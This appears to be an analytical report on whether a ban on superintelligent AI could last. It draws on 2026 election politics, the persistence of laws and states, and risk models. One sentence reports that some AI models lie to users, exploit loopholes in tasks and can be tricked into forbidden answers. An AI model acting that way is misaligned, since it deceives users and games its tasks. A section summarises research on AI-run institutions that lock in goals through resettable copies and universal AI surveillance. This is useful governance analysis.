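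Most people who object to data centres are not thinking about superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed having one built in their community. When people were asked for reasons in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI and the companies behind it.

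CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But an opponent of a data centre may be content if the company builds it two counties away, whereas a ban on superintelligence would fail if somebody built the system anywhere. A company could also win over its neighbours by supplying its own electricity and using less water, without making its AI any safer.

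### Campaign money

Two groups of donors spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. (It has no connection with the London firm of the same name that conducted Politico's poll.)

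Public First says it spent more than $63 million and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for AI groups, based on a tracker that counts House and Senate races.

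Leading the Future's success rate is misleading because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. In the most expensive contest, a June primary in New York, it spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending did not elect an ally. The victory also drew protests from OpenAI's employees, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million.

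Shortly before the November vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Two groups linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. White (2026) finds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the cryptocurrency and AI industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

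Spending did not guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. All this suggests that a rich industry cannot easily buy an AI-friendly government when voters are hostile. It doesn't show what would happen if few voters were paying attention and a lobbyist wanted only a small change to a technical limit.

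Neither side was campaigning for a ban. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI", and Anthropic would have to give up much of its business if Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill.

### The midterms and the Sanders-Casar bill

Democrats won both houses of Congress. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to frustration over high prices, the war with Iran and government corruption. Estimates of how much AI contributed depend on what pollsters asked. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be right, because people may call many issues important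 when asked about each one and still vote mainly on prices. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

Abbott had called Texas the future "epicenter of AI development" before he turned against data centres, and he still lost his election. His reversal shows how quickly an AI-friendly leader can change position under public pressure. A leader who supports restrictions mainly because they are popular could change back just as quickly.

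Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after the election. He adds that the bill's pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a figure missing from the sponsors' summary. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to introduce it again.

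The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation but not necessarily to a ban. By the morning after the election, Democrats had won a 54–44 majority in the Senate with two races undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Even if they win both, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Trump has promised to veto bills from the Democratic Congress, and overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. Some Democrats would probably oppose a ban too.

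The majority can investigate on its own. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the new House majority to treat protecting people from "AI billionaires" as one of its main tasks, Miller and colleagues report. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised many subpoenas. But a ban would probably have to wait at least until a new president takes office in January 2029. Two possible Democratic candidates set out their positions on AI in September 2026. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports.

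## How long laws and governments last

If a later Congress banned superintelligence, the record of other laws would give some idea of how long the ban might last. The most useful evidence comes from American states, where citizens often vote directly on proposed laws and sometimes decide them by very small margins.

### Close referendums

A law can last for a century but make little difference if the next generation would have passed it anyway, as with laws against kidnapping. Supporters of a ban need to know whether passing a law now changes what the law will be decades later, which is harder to measure than how long a law lasts. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to measure this using more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the abstract of his paper.

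He used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. He looked at referendums that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 percent. A measure that won 50.5 percent of the vote and one that won 49.5 percent are about equally popular, and a chance event such as rain on polling day could have reversed either result. If the measures that passed are in force far more often many years later than those that failed, passing them is the likely reason.

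Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a measure raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed later, within the first few years or decades, but few did after that.

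If 80 percent of laws survive a century, and the risk of a law ending is the same every year, that risk is about 0.22 percent a year. A ban with the same risk would last about 450 years on average. This estimate is a little high because a law that voters repealed and later restored counts as in force. The hundred-year result also depends on the oldest laws in the sample, since only referendums held by the early 1920s are a century old.

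Freitas-Groff thinks laws persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Interest in a subject peaks around the time of the vote and then returns to normal, and few politicians want to reopen an old question. He found no evidence that voters came to like a policy because it was in force. That counts against the theory in Coate and Morris's *Policy Persistence* that people who benefit from a policy act in ways that make them value it more. For example, a farmer might buy extra land because of a subsidy and then fight harder to keep the subsidy. If Freitas-Groff is right, many laws remain in force for reasons that have little to do with what voters currently want.

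### Would a ban last as well as an ordinary law?

Freitas-Groff found that ambitious laws were no less durable than modest ones. Neither his own ratings of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its effect on the budget predicted how long it would last. Persistence also looked similar across subjects and political leanings. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of foreign referendums and acts of Congress, so a ban would not need to pass by referendum to benefit from this persistence.

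Policies persisted somewhat less if they directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage before the campaign. A ban on superintelligence might drop out of the news if it affected only chip factories and a few large data centres. It would stay in the news if patients kept demanding exceptions or a foreign rival was ignoring it, and it would affect nearly everyone if it were extended to home computers.

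Policies that legislators can easily adjust also seemed less persistent. Freitas-Groff found hints of this for taxes and for bills in Congress, where a proposal that failed often passed later in a weaker form. His results are hard to apply to a ban because he counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. A weakened ban might permit the training run it was meant to prevent, whereas a weakened minimum wage still raises some people's pay.

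He suggests that changes in technology may make policies useless more often than politicians repeal them. For example, a ban with a fixed compute limit could become useless long before anyone repealed it.

Winning an election has a shorter effect than passing a law. *Long-term Consequences of Election Results* finds that the outcome of a close election affects the votes cast by a seat's occupants for more than a decade in the US House and more than two decades in the Senate. Supporters of a ban who briefly had a majority would therefore probably do better to pass a statute than to rely on electing sympathetic successors.

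### Constitutions

Governments could also write the ban into a constitution, as the United States did with alcohol. The Eighteenth Amendment took effect in January 1920 and was repealed in December 1933, even though repeal required the approval of three-quarters of the states. Prohibition directly affected a large part of the population and was almost always in the news.

Whole constitutions often don't last long either. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half survive more than nineteen years. Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years, which he calculated was about how long it took for half the adults alive at any moment to die.

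The average lifespan of a constitution varies greatly by region. An early version of the research, described in University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), gave about 10 years for Africa and 12.4 for Latin America. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones later calculated a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Many of the others could not have, because they were adopted less than 100 years ago.

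Elkins reports in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) that the risk of a constitution ending peaks at age fifteen, at about 27 per 1,000 a year, and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. Rates this low would give a median life of more than 25 years, so the book's figure of nineteen years was presumably calculated differently. If the risk then stayed at 2 percent a year, about 13 percent of the constitutions that reached fifty would survive another century.

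Wars and other crises are among the main dangers to constitutions. In the paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins and his colleagues also emphasise ambitious leaders who want to escape the limits on their power. They write in the book's *Conclusion* (2012) that constitutions last longer if they are flexible, specific and inclusive. The MIRI draft sets detailed limits that officials can revise, so it is both specific and flexible. It is less inclusive, since only the United States and China would sit on the Council at first. Flexibility is also riskier for a ban than for a constitution, because officials who can tighten the limits can usually loosen them too.

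Laws can outlast the constitution they were passed under. The French Civil Code of 1804 is still in force, with many amendments, although France has since changed several times between kingdom, republic and empire. A new government with urgent problems may keep its predecessor's ban because it has no time to reconsider it.

### States

A revolution or conquest that destroyed the state itself would be a greater threat. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states using methods from medical research on human mortality. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries or so and then levelled off. They suggest that states may become less resilient as inequality grows, the environment deteriorates and administration becomes more complex.

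The main dataset covers 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A few lasted much longer than usual, but Chinese dynasties over the past two thousand years lasted at most around 300 years. Resilience, a website about social and environmental change, describes a second dataset of 291 societies that gives similar results.

A modern state has hospitals, telephones and a professional civil service, so these figures are a poor basis for predicting when the United States will end. But they cast doubt on the assumption that institutions always become more secure with age. *Cliophysics*, a study of African governments, found that in some countries the risk of a change of regime fell at first, stayed low for a time and then rose again as the government lost legitimacy.

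### When failure is certain

These records matter because the sceptics' conclusion depends on how the yearly risk changes. Let h1 be the chance that a ban ends in its first year, h2 the chance that it ends in its second year if it survived the first, and so on. The chance that it lasts T years is

S(T) = (1 − h1)(1 − h2) … (1 − hT)

If the yearly risks of failure are small, a ban's chance of surviving is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of those risks. The ban has a chance of lasting forever only if H stays below some finite limit as the years add up. Otherwise its chance of surviving falls towards zero, and it is certain to fail eventually.

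The table compares four patterns:

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 13% | 0.2% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Always 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, then ½% after 50 years, ⅓% after 100, ¼% after 150 and so on | 57% | 38% | 22% | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 48% | 48% |

Of the two bans whose risk declines, one is certain to fail eventually and the other has nearly an even chance of lasting forever. Nobody could tell them apart from a hundred years of records, and no modern technology ban has lasted that long.

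The average risk that a constitution will end can fall with age even if no constitution becomes safer, because the weak ones tend to fail first. Suppose that half of all constitutions have a 4 percent yearly risk of ending and half have a 1 percent risk. The average starts at 2.5 percent. After fifty years most of the weaker ones are gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.5 percent. This may explain some of the decline that Elkins found. If so, an old ban would deserve more confidence than a new one because it had probably been sturdy from the start, but nobody could count on its risk continuing to fall.

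None of the historical records gives a good reason to expect the yearly risk to fall to zero. For premodern states, it levelled off above zero. A ban that faces a constant risk above zero is certain to fail eventually, but it may still last a very long time. At 0.05 percent a year, it has a 95 percent chance of lasting a century and a 61 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

A ban can also fail in several ways, and the risks add up. Suppose the yearly chance of repeal is 0.2 percent, close to the rate implied by Freitas-Groff's figures. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance is 0.3 percent for the collapse of the state and 1 percent for defection by a foreign rival. The ban would then have a 1.5 percent chance of failing each year and a 22 percent chance of lasting a century. Making repeal impossible would raise the chance of lasting a century only to 27 percent.

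### Lapses that governments repair

So far the calculations have assumed that a ban ends only once. But a government can restore a ban that has lapsed, as Trump did in 2025 with the pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Suppose a ban on superintelligence lapses once every 50 years on average, and each lapse has a 20 percent chance of producing superintelligence before a government restores the ban. The average time until someone builds superintelligence is then 50 / 0.2, or 250 years. The risk of a lapse is 2 percent a year, but the risk of superintelligence is only 0.4 percent a year. Over a century, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one lapse, but a 67 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligence.

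Many lapses in a ban may be too short for developers to build superintelligence, which weakens the sceptics' fourth premise, that one long enough lapse suffices. If developers had a 5 percent chance of success in each year of a lapse, their overall chance would be 19 percent over four years and 46 percent over twelve. Countries with frequent elections might restore a ban sooner than a dictatorship whose ruler had lost interest in it.

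The 20 percent risk from each lapse would probably rise over time, because developers could achieve more in the same time as training becomes cheaper. If it rose steadily to 60 percent over a century, the chance of getting through the century without superintelligence would fall from 67 to about 45 percent. A lapse would also let companies stock up on chips and train new engineers, which would make the restored ban harder to enforce.

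### How advanced AI could preserve a government's goals

To bring the yearly risk close to zero, a government would have to remove the usual causes of political change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this technically possible, and that an institution using it could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and they have in mind roughly human-level systems, not superintelligence. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

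They begin with four reasons why governments have been unstable in the past:

| Cause of change | An example they give | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China changed the ruling ideology | AI officials that never age and have spare copies |
| New technology and social change | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | An institution so dominant that no invention lets a rival overtake it |
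| Coups and revolutions | Soldiers overthrow a government or refuse to defend it | AI systems that replace soldiers and police and share the government's goals |

Only a world government, or something similarly broad, would entirely remove the threat of foreign intervention. AGI alone would not do that, but Finnveden and colleagues speculate that it could help countries cooperate. The countries could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it.

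The first step in preserving a goal is to record it precisely. A written law leaves gaps, and after the legislators die, nobody can ask them how they would have filled those gaps. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AI system could discuss many different borderline cases with the legislators who wrote a law and then serve as a judge. If someone invented a new way to train neural networks in 2300, officials could start a fresh copy of the original judge and ask whether a ban on superintelligent AI covered it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

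Computers can store such a judge almost perfectly. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001 percent. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world would protect the data against earthquakes and fires.

But a system whose goals are stored accurately must still learn about a changing world, and its goals might change as it learns. The institution could therefore reset its AI systems often to a tested state. It could also have less experienced copies supervise the others, or have copies that had received the evidence in different orders vote on important decisions. If some argument still kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could forbid them to think about it. In the extreme, it could stop all scientific and philosophical progress.

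The last step is to stop outsiders from overthrowing the institution. Finnveden and colleagues think it could assign a separate AI system to watch each person, though they expect much less surveillance to be enough. In 2022, renting computing power at least comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year, several times the average person's share of world output. The proposal therefore depends on AGI making computation much cheaper and the world much richer, as they expect.

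Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing information and defending a dominant institution. They are less sure that anyone can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, and they cannot rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. This judgement concerns technology that does not exist, so it deserves less weight than the records of real governments, although those governments never had officials they could copy and reset.

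An institution could become this stable gradually. It could aim to last a few decades, use that time to make itself more secure, and then aim for a few centuries. This is one way the yearly risk could fall fast enough to give the ban a chance of lasting indefinitely.

Finnveden and colleagues also point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. The sceptics' reasoning about failure therefore applies equally to lock-in. Suppose a ban has a 1 percent chance of failing each year and a 0.5 percent chance of becoming locked in. One or the other will eventually happen, and the chance that lock-in comes first is 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one in three.

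### What a government that refuses AGI gives up

AGI might be the best means of making a ban permanent, but a government that enforced something like MIRI's draft could not use AGI in this way, because the ban would prevent anyone from developing it. The government would have to rely on people to enforce the ban. Its leaders would die, its police could join a coup, and its judges would reinterpret old definitions.

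A narrower ban might avoid this problem by allowing human-level AI and forbidding anything more capable. Finnveden and colleagues similarly mention that a dominant institution might rely on less capable AI because that AI's goals were more stable, and prohibit superior systems that could threaten the institution.

An AI system that can do every human job can also do AI research. If a government used a million such systems as inspectors to enforce a ban, a later ruler who wanted superintelligence could instruct them to develop it instead. They might refuse if their goals were fixed, but then the government would have to get those goals right the first time.

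That requires solving the alignment problem, at least for systems about as capable as people. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than aligning superintelligence. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it would have no competitors. Supporters of a ban would probably reply that building AGI is one of the risks they want to avoid. If researchers learned to align human-level systems reliably, many people would take that as a reason to relax the ban, even though the same methods might fail on something much more capable.

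Finnveden and colleagues concede that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability, though they do not specify the combination. Existing AI can recognise faces and read messages, so a restrictive government could use it to catch more violators. But it would still need people to decide whom to arrest, and they could change their minds.

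### Bryan Caplan's totalitarian world state

In a 2008 book chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan described how a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly every part of people's lives, might last indefinitely without AGI. The best-known examples did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China moderated their ideologies after Stalin and Mao died.

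Caplan concluded that succession is the key to how long a totalitarian state lasts. He argued (quoted in Econlib, 2005) that while free countries exist, totalitarian states that isolate their future leaders from foreign influence fall dangerously behind their rivals. If they don't isolate them, those future leaders see that people elsewhere live better and lose faith in the system. A world government would not have this problem, because it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it, and its citizens would have no free country to compare with their own.

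Technology could also make such a government last longer. In the passage on Econlib, Caplan warned that the most dangerous inventions would be those that helped solve the problem of succession. A drug that greatly extended a leader's life might do that, and so might a reliable test of a successor's loyalty. Neither obviously needs human-level AI. If a world government of this kind opposed superintelligence, it might be able to enforce a ban and keep obeying the ban itself.

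Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more (Econlib, 2008). He called this a guess. The chance of such a government arising, lasting that long and also banning superintelligence must be lower, since many dictators would want the technology. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, a government would need an average yearly risk of ending of about 0.07 percent, roughly a third of the rate for close referendums.

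Some evidence weighs against Caplan's emphasis on succession. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. Caplan could answer that totalitarian rulers are unusually secure, as Stalin and Mao were until they died. North Korea is harder for him to explain. Its rulers have passed power from father to son twice since 1948 without giving up their system, despite bordering a much richer South Korea.

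A regime can also outlast its policies. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but within a few years of Mao's death in 1976 it began to bring back private business, which he had nearly eliminated. A party that could do that and stay in power could also abandon a ban on superintelligence. If leaders lived longer, such reversals would be rarer, but the ban would depend on the opinions of a few people. A 150-year-old ruler who feared death might lift the ban in the hope that superintelligence could save him.

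A world state would also have to be established in the first place. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, shares Caplan's fear of world government but put the chance that one would turn totalitarian within the next century or two at far less than 50 percent.

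A world state could collapse even without foreign rivals. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of premodern farming societies in which 30 percent of states collapsed because of internal crises and their neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but all of them eventually collapsed because their populations grew until too many members of the elite were competing for too few positions. A modern world state would not depend on farming in the same way, and it could monitor its elite far better. But it would still have to satisfy the officials and soldiers who kept it in power, unless it replaced them with the kind of AI it had banned.

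## What a ban is worth if it cannot last

A ban on superintelligence can be the safeguard itself, keeping people safe only while it lasts. It can also gain time to prepare protection that will outlast it, much as a quarantine holds back a disease until doctors have a vaccine. If no ban can last, the first purpose is hopeless in the long run, but the second may not be, since a one-year quarantine can be worthwhile even if nobody could keep it up for ten.

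The time a ban gains depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A worldwide ban could gain much more. In 2023 Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, tried an online forecasting tool that predicted a "singularity" (a sudden, AI-driven acceleration of technology) in 2040. Even when he set drastic limits on computing power, he could not push the date past 2070.

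### MIRI's exit plan

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time a ban provides to make people more intelligent. They don't think alignment is unsolvable, but *Why would making humans smarter help?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that at the present level of human intelligence, believing you have a solution is poor evidence that you have one. They want researchers clever enough never to predict that an engineering project will finish on time and within budget unless it will. Such people might align a superintelligence on the first attempt.

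The AI companies plan instead to have AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares think that means trusting machines nobody understands. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls human enhancement one of the most hopeful strategies available, though neither easy nor guaranteed. It adds that even if enhanced people failed at alignment, they might write better treaties and laws.

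The blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) supports enhancing human intelligence with a "reversal test". If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, then making them more intelligent should, because it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest. But this shows at most which direction is better. More intelligent people would also be better at finding cheap ways to build AI, and some of them might want to build it.

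Critics doubt that enhancement could arrive in time. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post, argues that the available methods would probably achieve little before human-level AI appears, and that enhanced people could keep up with improving AI for only weeks or months. A critic in the discussion of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* makes a similar point about AI arriving within 15 years, and would rather work on alignment directly. Both objections assume that AI development continues. A long enough ban would answer them, which is why MIRI wants a ban and enhancement together.

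The ban would have to be long, though. If clinics began altering embryos in the fifth year of a ban and the children started research at 25, the first would start in year 30. A treatment for adults would be quicker, if anyone found one. Many governments also forbid heritable genome editing, so if enhancement depended on it, they would have to lift one popular prohibition while keeping another. Alexander thinks genetic enhancement is even easier to ban than AI.

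### Research, preparation and reflection

Ordinary alignment research is the most obvious use of the time a ban provides. Scher and colleagues think the research badly needs more time, because developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick the leading models into producing forbidden answers, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks.

The main objection is that researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, and a ban would deny them the advanced ones. In Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), safety improves at a moderate pace until human-level AI exists, then very fast for weeks or months while researchers study the real system, then fairly fast for about a year before slowing again. A pause is therefore most valuable after developers have built the system and before they release it widely, so Bostrom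 advises building it quickly and releasing it slowly.

His rates of progress are assumptions, and his advice requires somebody to recognise when to pause. Alexander points out that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous. MIRI would stop earlier, before AI systems could automate AI research, because it expects control to become much harder after that. The disagreement is mostly about whether a system advanced enough for researchers to learn what they need from it is still safe enough to study.

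Governments could also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment, criminal uses of AI and dangerous concentrations of power. These preparations might take years rather than decades, so even a short ban could help. But legislators often put off hard decisions until they have to make them, and a ban would remove the urgency. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when they need it.

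The most ambitious proposal is the philosopher Toby Ord's "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what it wants before starting anything irreversible. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, has suggested that it might last "a million years", according to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Barnett agrees that more time for philosophy would be valuable but expects each extra year to add less. A ban that needed harsh surveillance could also defeat the purpose of the reflection, because citizens who feared the police would be less likely to question official beliefs. A thirty-year ban would probably be too short for philosophers to settle questions they have disagreed about for more than two thousand years.

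### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would soon have cured ageing and most diseases, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million preventable deaths, and at the same rate a 36-year delay would mean about 2.2 billion. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to live until the surgeon arrives.

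Fewer people would die waiting for superintelligence if medicine improved without it. Bostrom imagines treatments that cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People would then be no more likely to die during a fifty-year wait for safer AI than during a ten-year wait now. So the medical research that MIRI would leave legal could make a long ban much easier to justify.

Delay also leaves people exposed to other disasters that superintelligence might prevent. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. Without AI, he thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that within a century people will be "dead or careening towards Venezuela", most likely because of engineered diseases. These figures are hard to compare because the second includes economic collapse, which countries can recover from, unlike extinction. He expects the other dangers to take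 a few generations to become critical, so a ban would add less of this risk in its first decades than later. He concludes that short, well-designed pauses could be worthwhile.

### Compute overhang and the next builder

The end of a ban could be dangerous too. Suppose a government forbids large training runs but not hardware development. Hardware gets cheaper by a factor of 1.3 a year, while secret and permitted research improves methods by a factor of 1.15 a year. After twenty years, the same budget buys about 190 times as many operations, and each operation achieves 16 times as much. A developer who resumed training the day the ban ended could have roughly 3,000 times the effective computing power that the same budget bought when the ban began. Without the ban, people would have spent those years living with a series of slightly better systems and correcting what went wrong.

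MIRI's draft would reduce this overhang by restricting research on chips and methods, although factories could keep making chips as long as inspectors tracked them. A government that chose to end the ban could raise the compute limit in small steps. The overhang is therefore most dangerous when a ban collapses and nobody controls the restart. Barnett points out that fear of a sudden jump might also make governments reluctant to lift the ban, which would let the overhang grow.

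The next developers to build after a ban may be less careful than today's, because careful companies are the most likely to obey it. In the 2023 debate that Alexander summarised, Nora Belrose expected the researchers least concerned about safety to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely. She also expected the decision to end a pause to become a "culture war issue", with little connection to the state of safety research. Bostrom worries about exemptions for national security, which would move the work from companies to armies.

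Supporters of a ban can reply that today's developers aren't especially careful. Scher and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which even developers who fear a catastrophe keep racing because others would continue without them. A later developer working under a strict treaty, after decades of research, might be much safer, though a rogue government with a secret data centre probably would not be.

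### "Astronomical Waste"

Some philosophers think delay would be justified even if the losses from it were enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by calculating how many potential lives are lost to delay if humanity could eventually settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion potential human lives.

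Bostrom still argued against haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute share of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so if the future could last billions of years, making humanity one percentage point more likely to reach it would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Barnett lists four assumptions behind this conclusion and finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling:

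- Two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one.
- It would not matter morally if other people replaced everyone now alive.
- Delay does not make the eventual civilisation any less valuable.
- A benefit in the distant future counts as much as the same benefit now.

Bostrom had partly anticipated the first and last of these. He thought it was enough for some significant part of what matters to add up in this way, and that the conclusion could still hold if the future were discounted a little. Dropping the first assumption also makes delay less harmful in one respect, because losing a second galaxy matters little if it would have added little.

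The second assumption is easier to challenge. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter who has it, thinks a life in another galaxy can make up for a death today. Most people do not think like that. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die of old age before the benefits arrived.

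Barnett objects to the third by arguing that people who think human values are fragile enough for an AI to get them wrong should also expect those values to change over a million years of cultural and biological evolution. This is persuasive against a delay of a million years, but much less so against a delay of thirty.

"Astronomical Waste" supports a long ban only if the ban makes people safer overall, because waiting has its own risks. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of a good future from 80 to 81 percent, but each year of waiting carries a 0.1 percent risk of human extinction from other causes. The gain would then justify a delay of only about 12 years.

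### When would total risk be lowest?

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that the risk halves for every 20 years of delay because researchers learn how to build it safely. Suppose also that each year of delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk from pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that superintelligence would remove. After t years, the total risk in percent is

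R(t) = 20 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.2t

Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total because it counts some deaths twice. With these invented inputs, the total is lowest after about 36 years, at about 13 percent. At that point, another year of learning reduces the first risk by exactly as much as it adds to the second.

| Years of delay | Risk from building | Other risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
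| 10 | 14.1% | 2% | 16.1% |
| 20 | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 36 | 5.7% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 20% | 20.6% |

With these figures, a ban doesn't have to last very long to be useful. One that ends after 20 years achieves about 85 percent of the possible reduction, while one that lasts a century leaves people slightly worse off than if they had built superintelligence at once.

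The best delay depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence is at the start. It would be about 79 years if the starting risk were 90 percent, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. If the starting risk were 5 percent, there should be no delay, because the first year of waiting would add more risk than it removed. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay would be about nine years if the other dangers added 0.5 points a year, in line with Alexander's 50 percent per century.

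Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived a general rule for when to launch AGI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year and the other risk is 0.1 percent a year, people should launch once the AI risk is down to about 1 percent. But a government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept an AI risk of about 9 percent. A safety technique that cut the risk from 16 to 8 percent could therefore do harm by persuading such a government to launch when everyone else would be better off waiting.

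### If delay teaches nothing

The case for a temporary ban depends on what people learn during it. If they learn nothing, the risk from building stays at 20 percent and each year of delay only makes things worse. After 36 years, the total would be about 27 percent. More generally, the best delay changes with the speed of learning:

| Time for the risk from building to halve | Best delay | Lowest total risk |
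|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 19 years | 5% |
| 20 years | 36 years | 13% |
| 50 years | 24 years | 19% |
| Never | None | 20% |

Very fast learning favours a shorter ban because people finish sooner, and very slow learning does too because they gain too little from waiting. Bostrom found the same pattern in his 2026 models.

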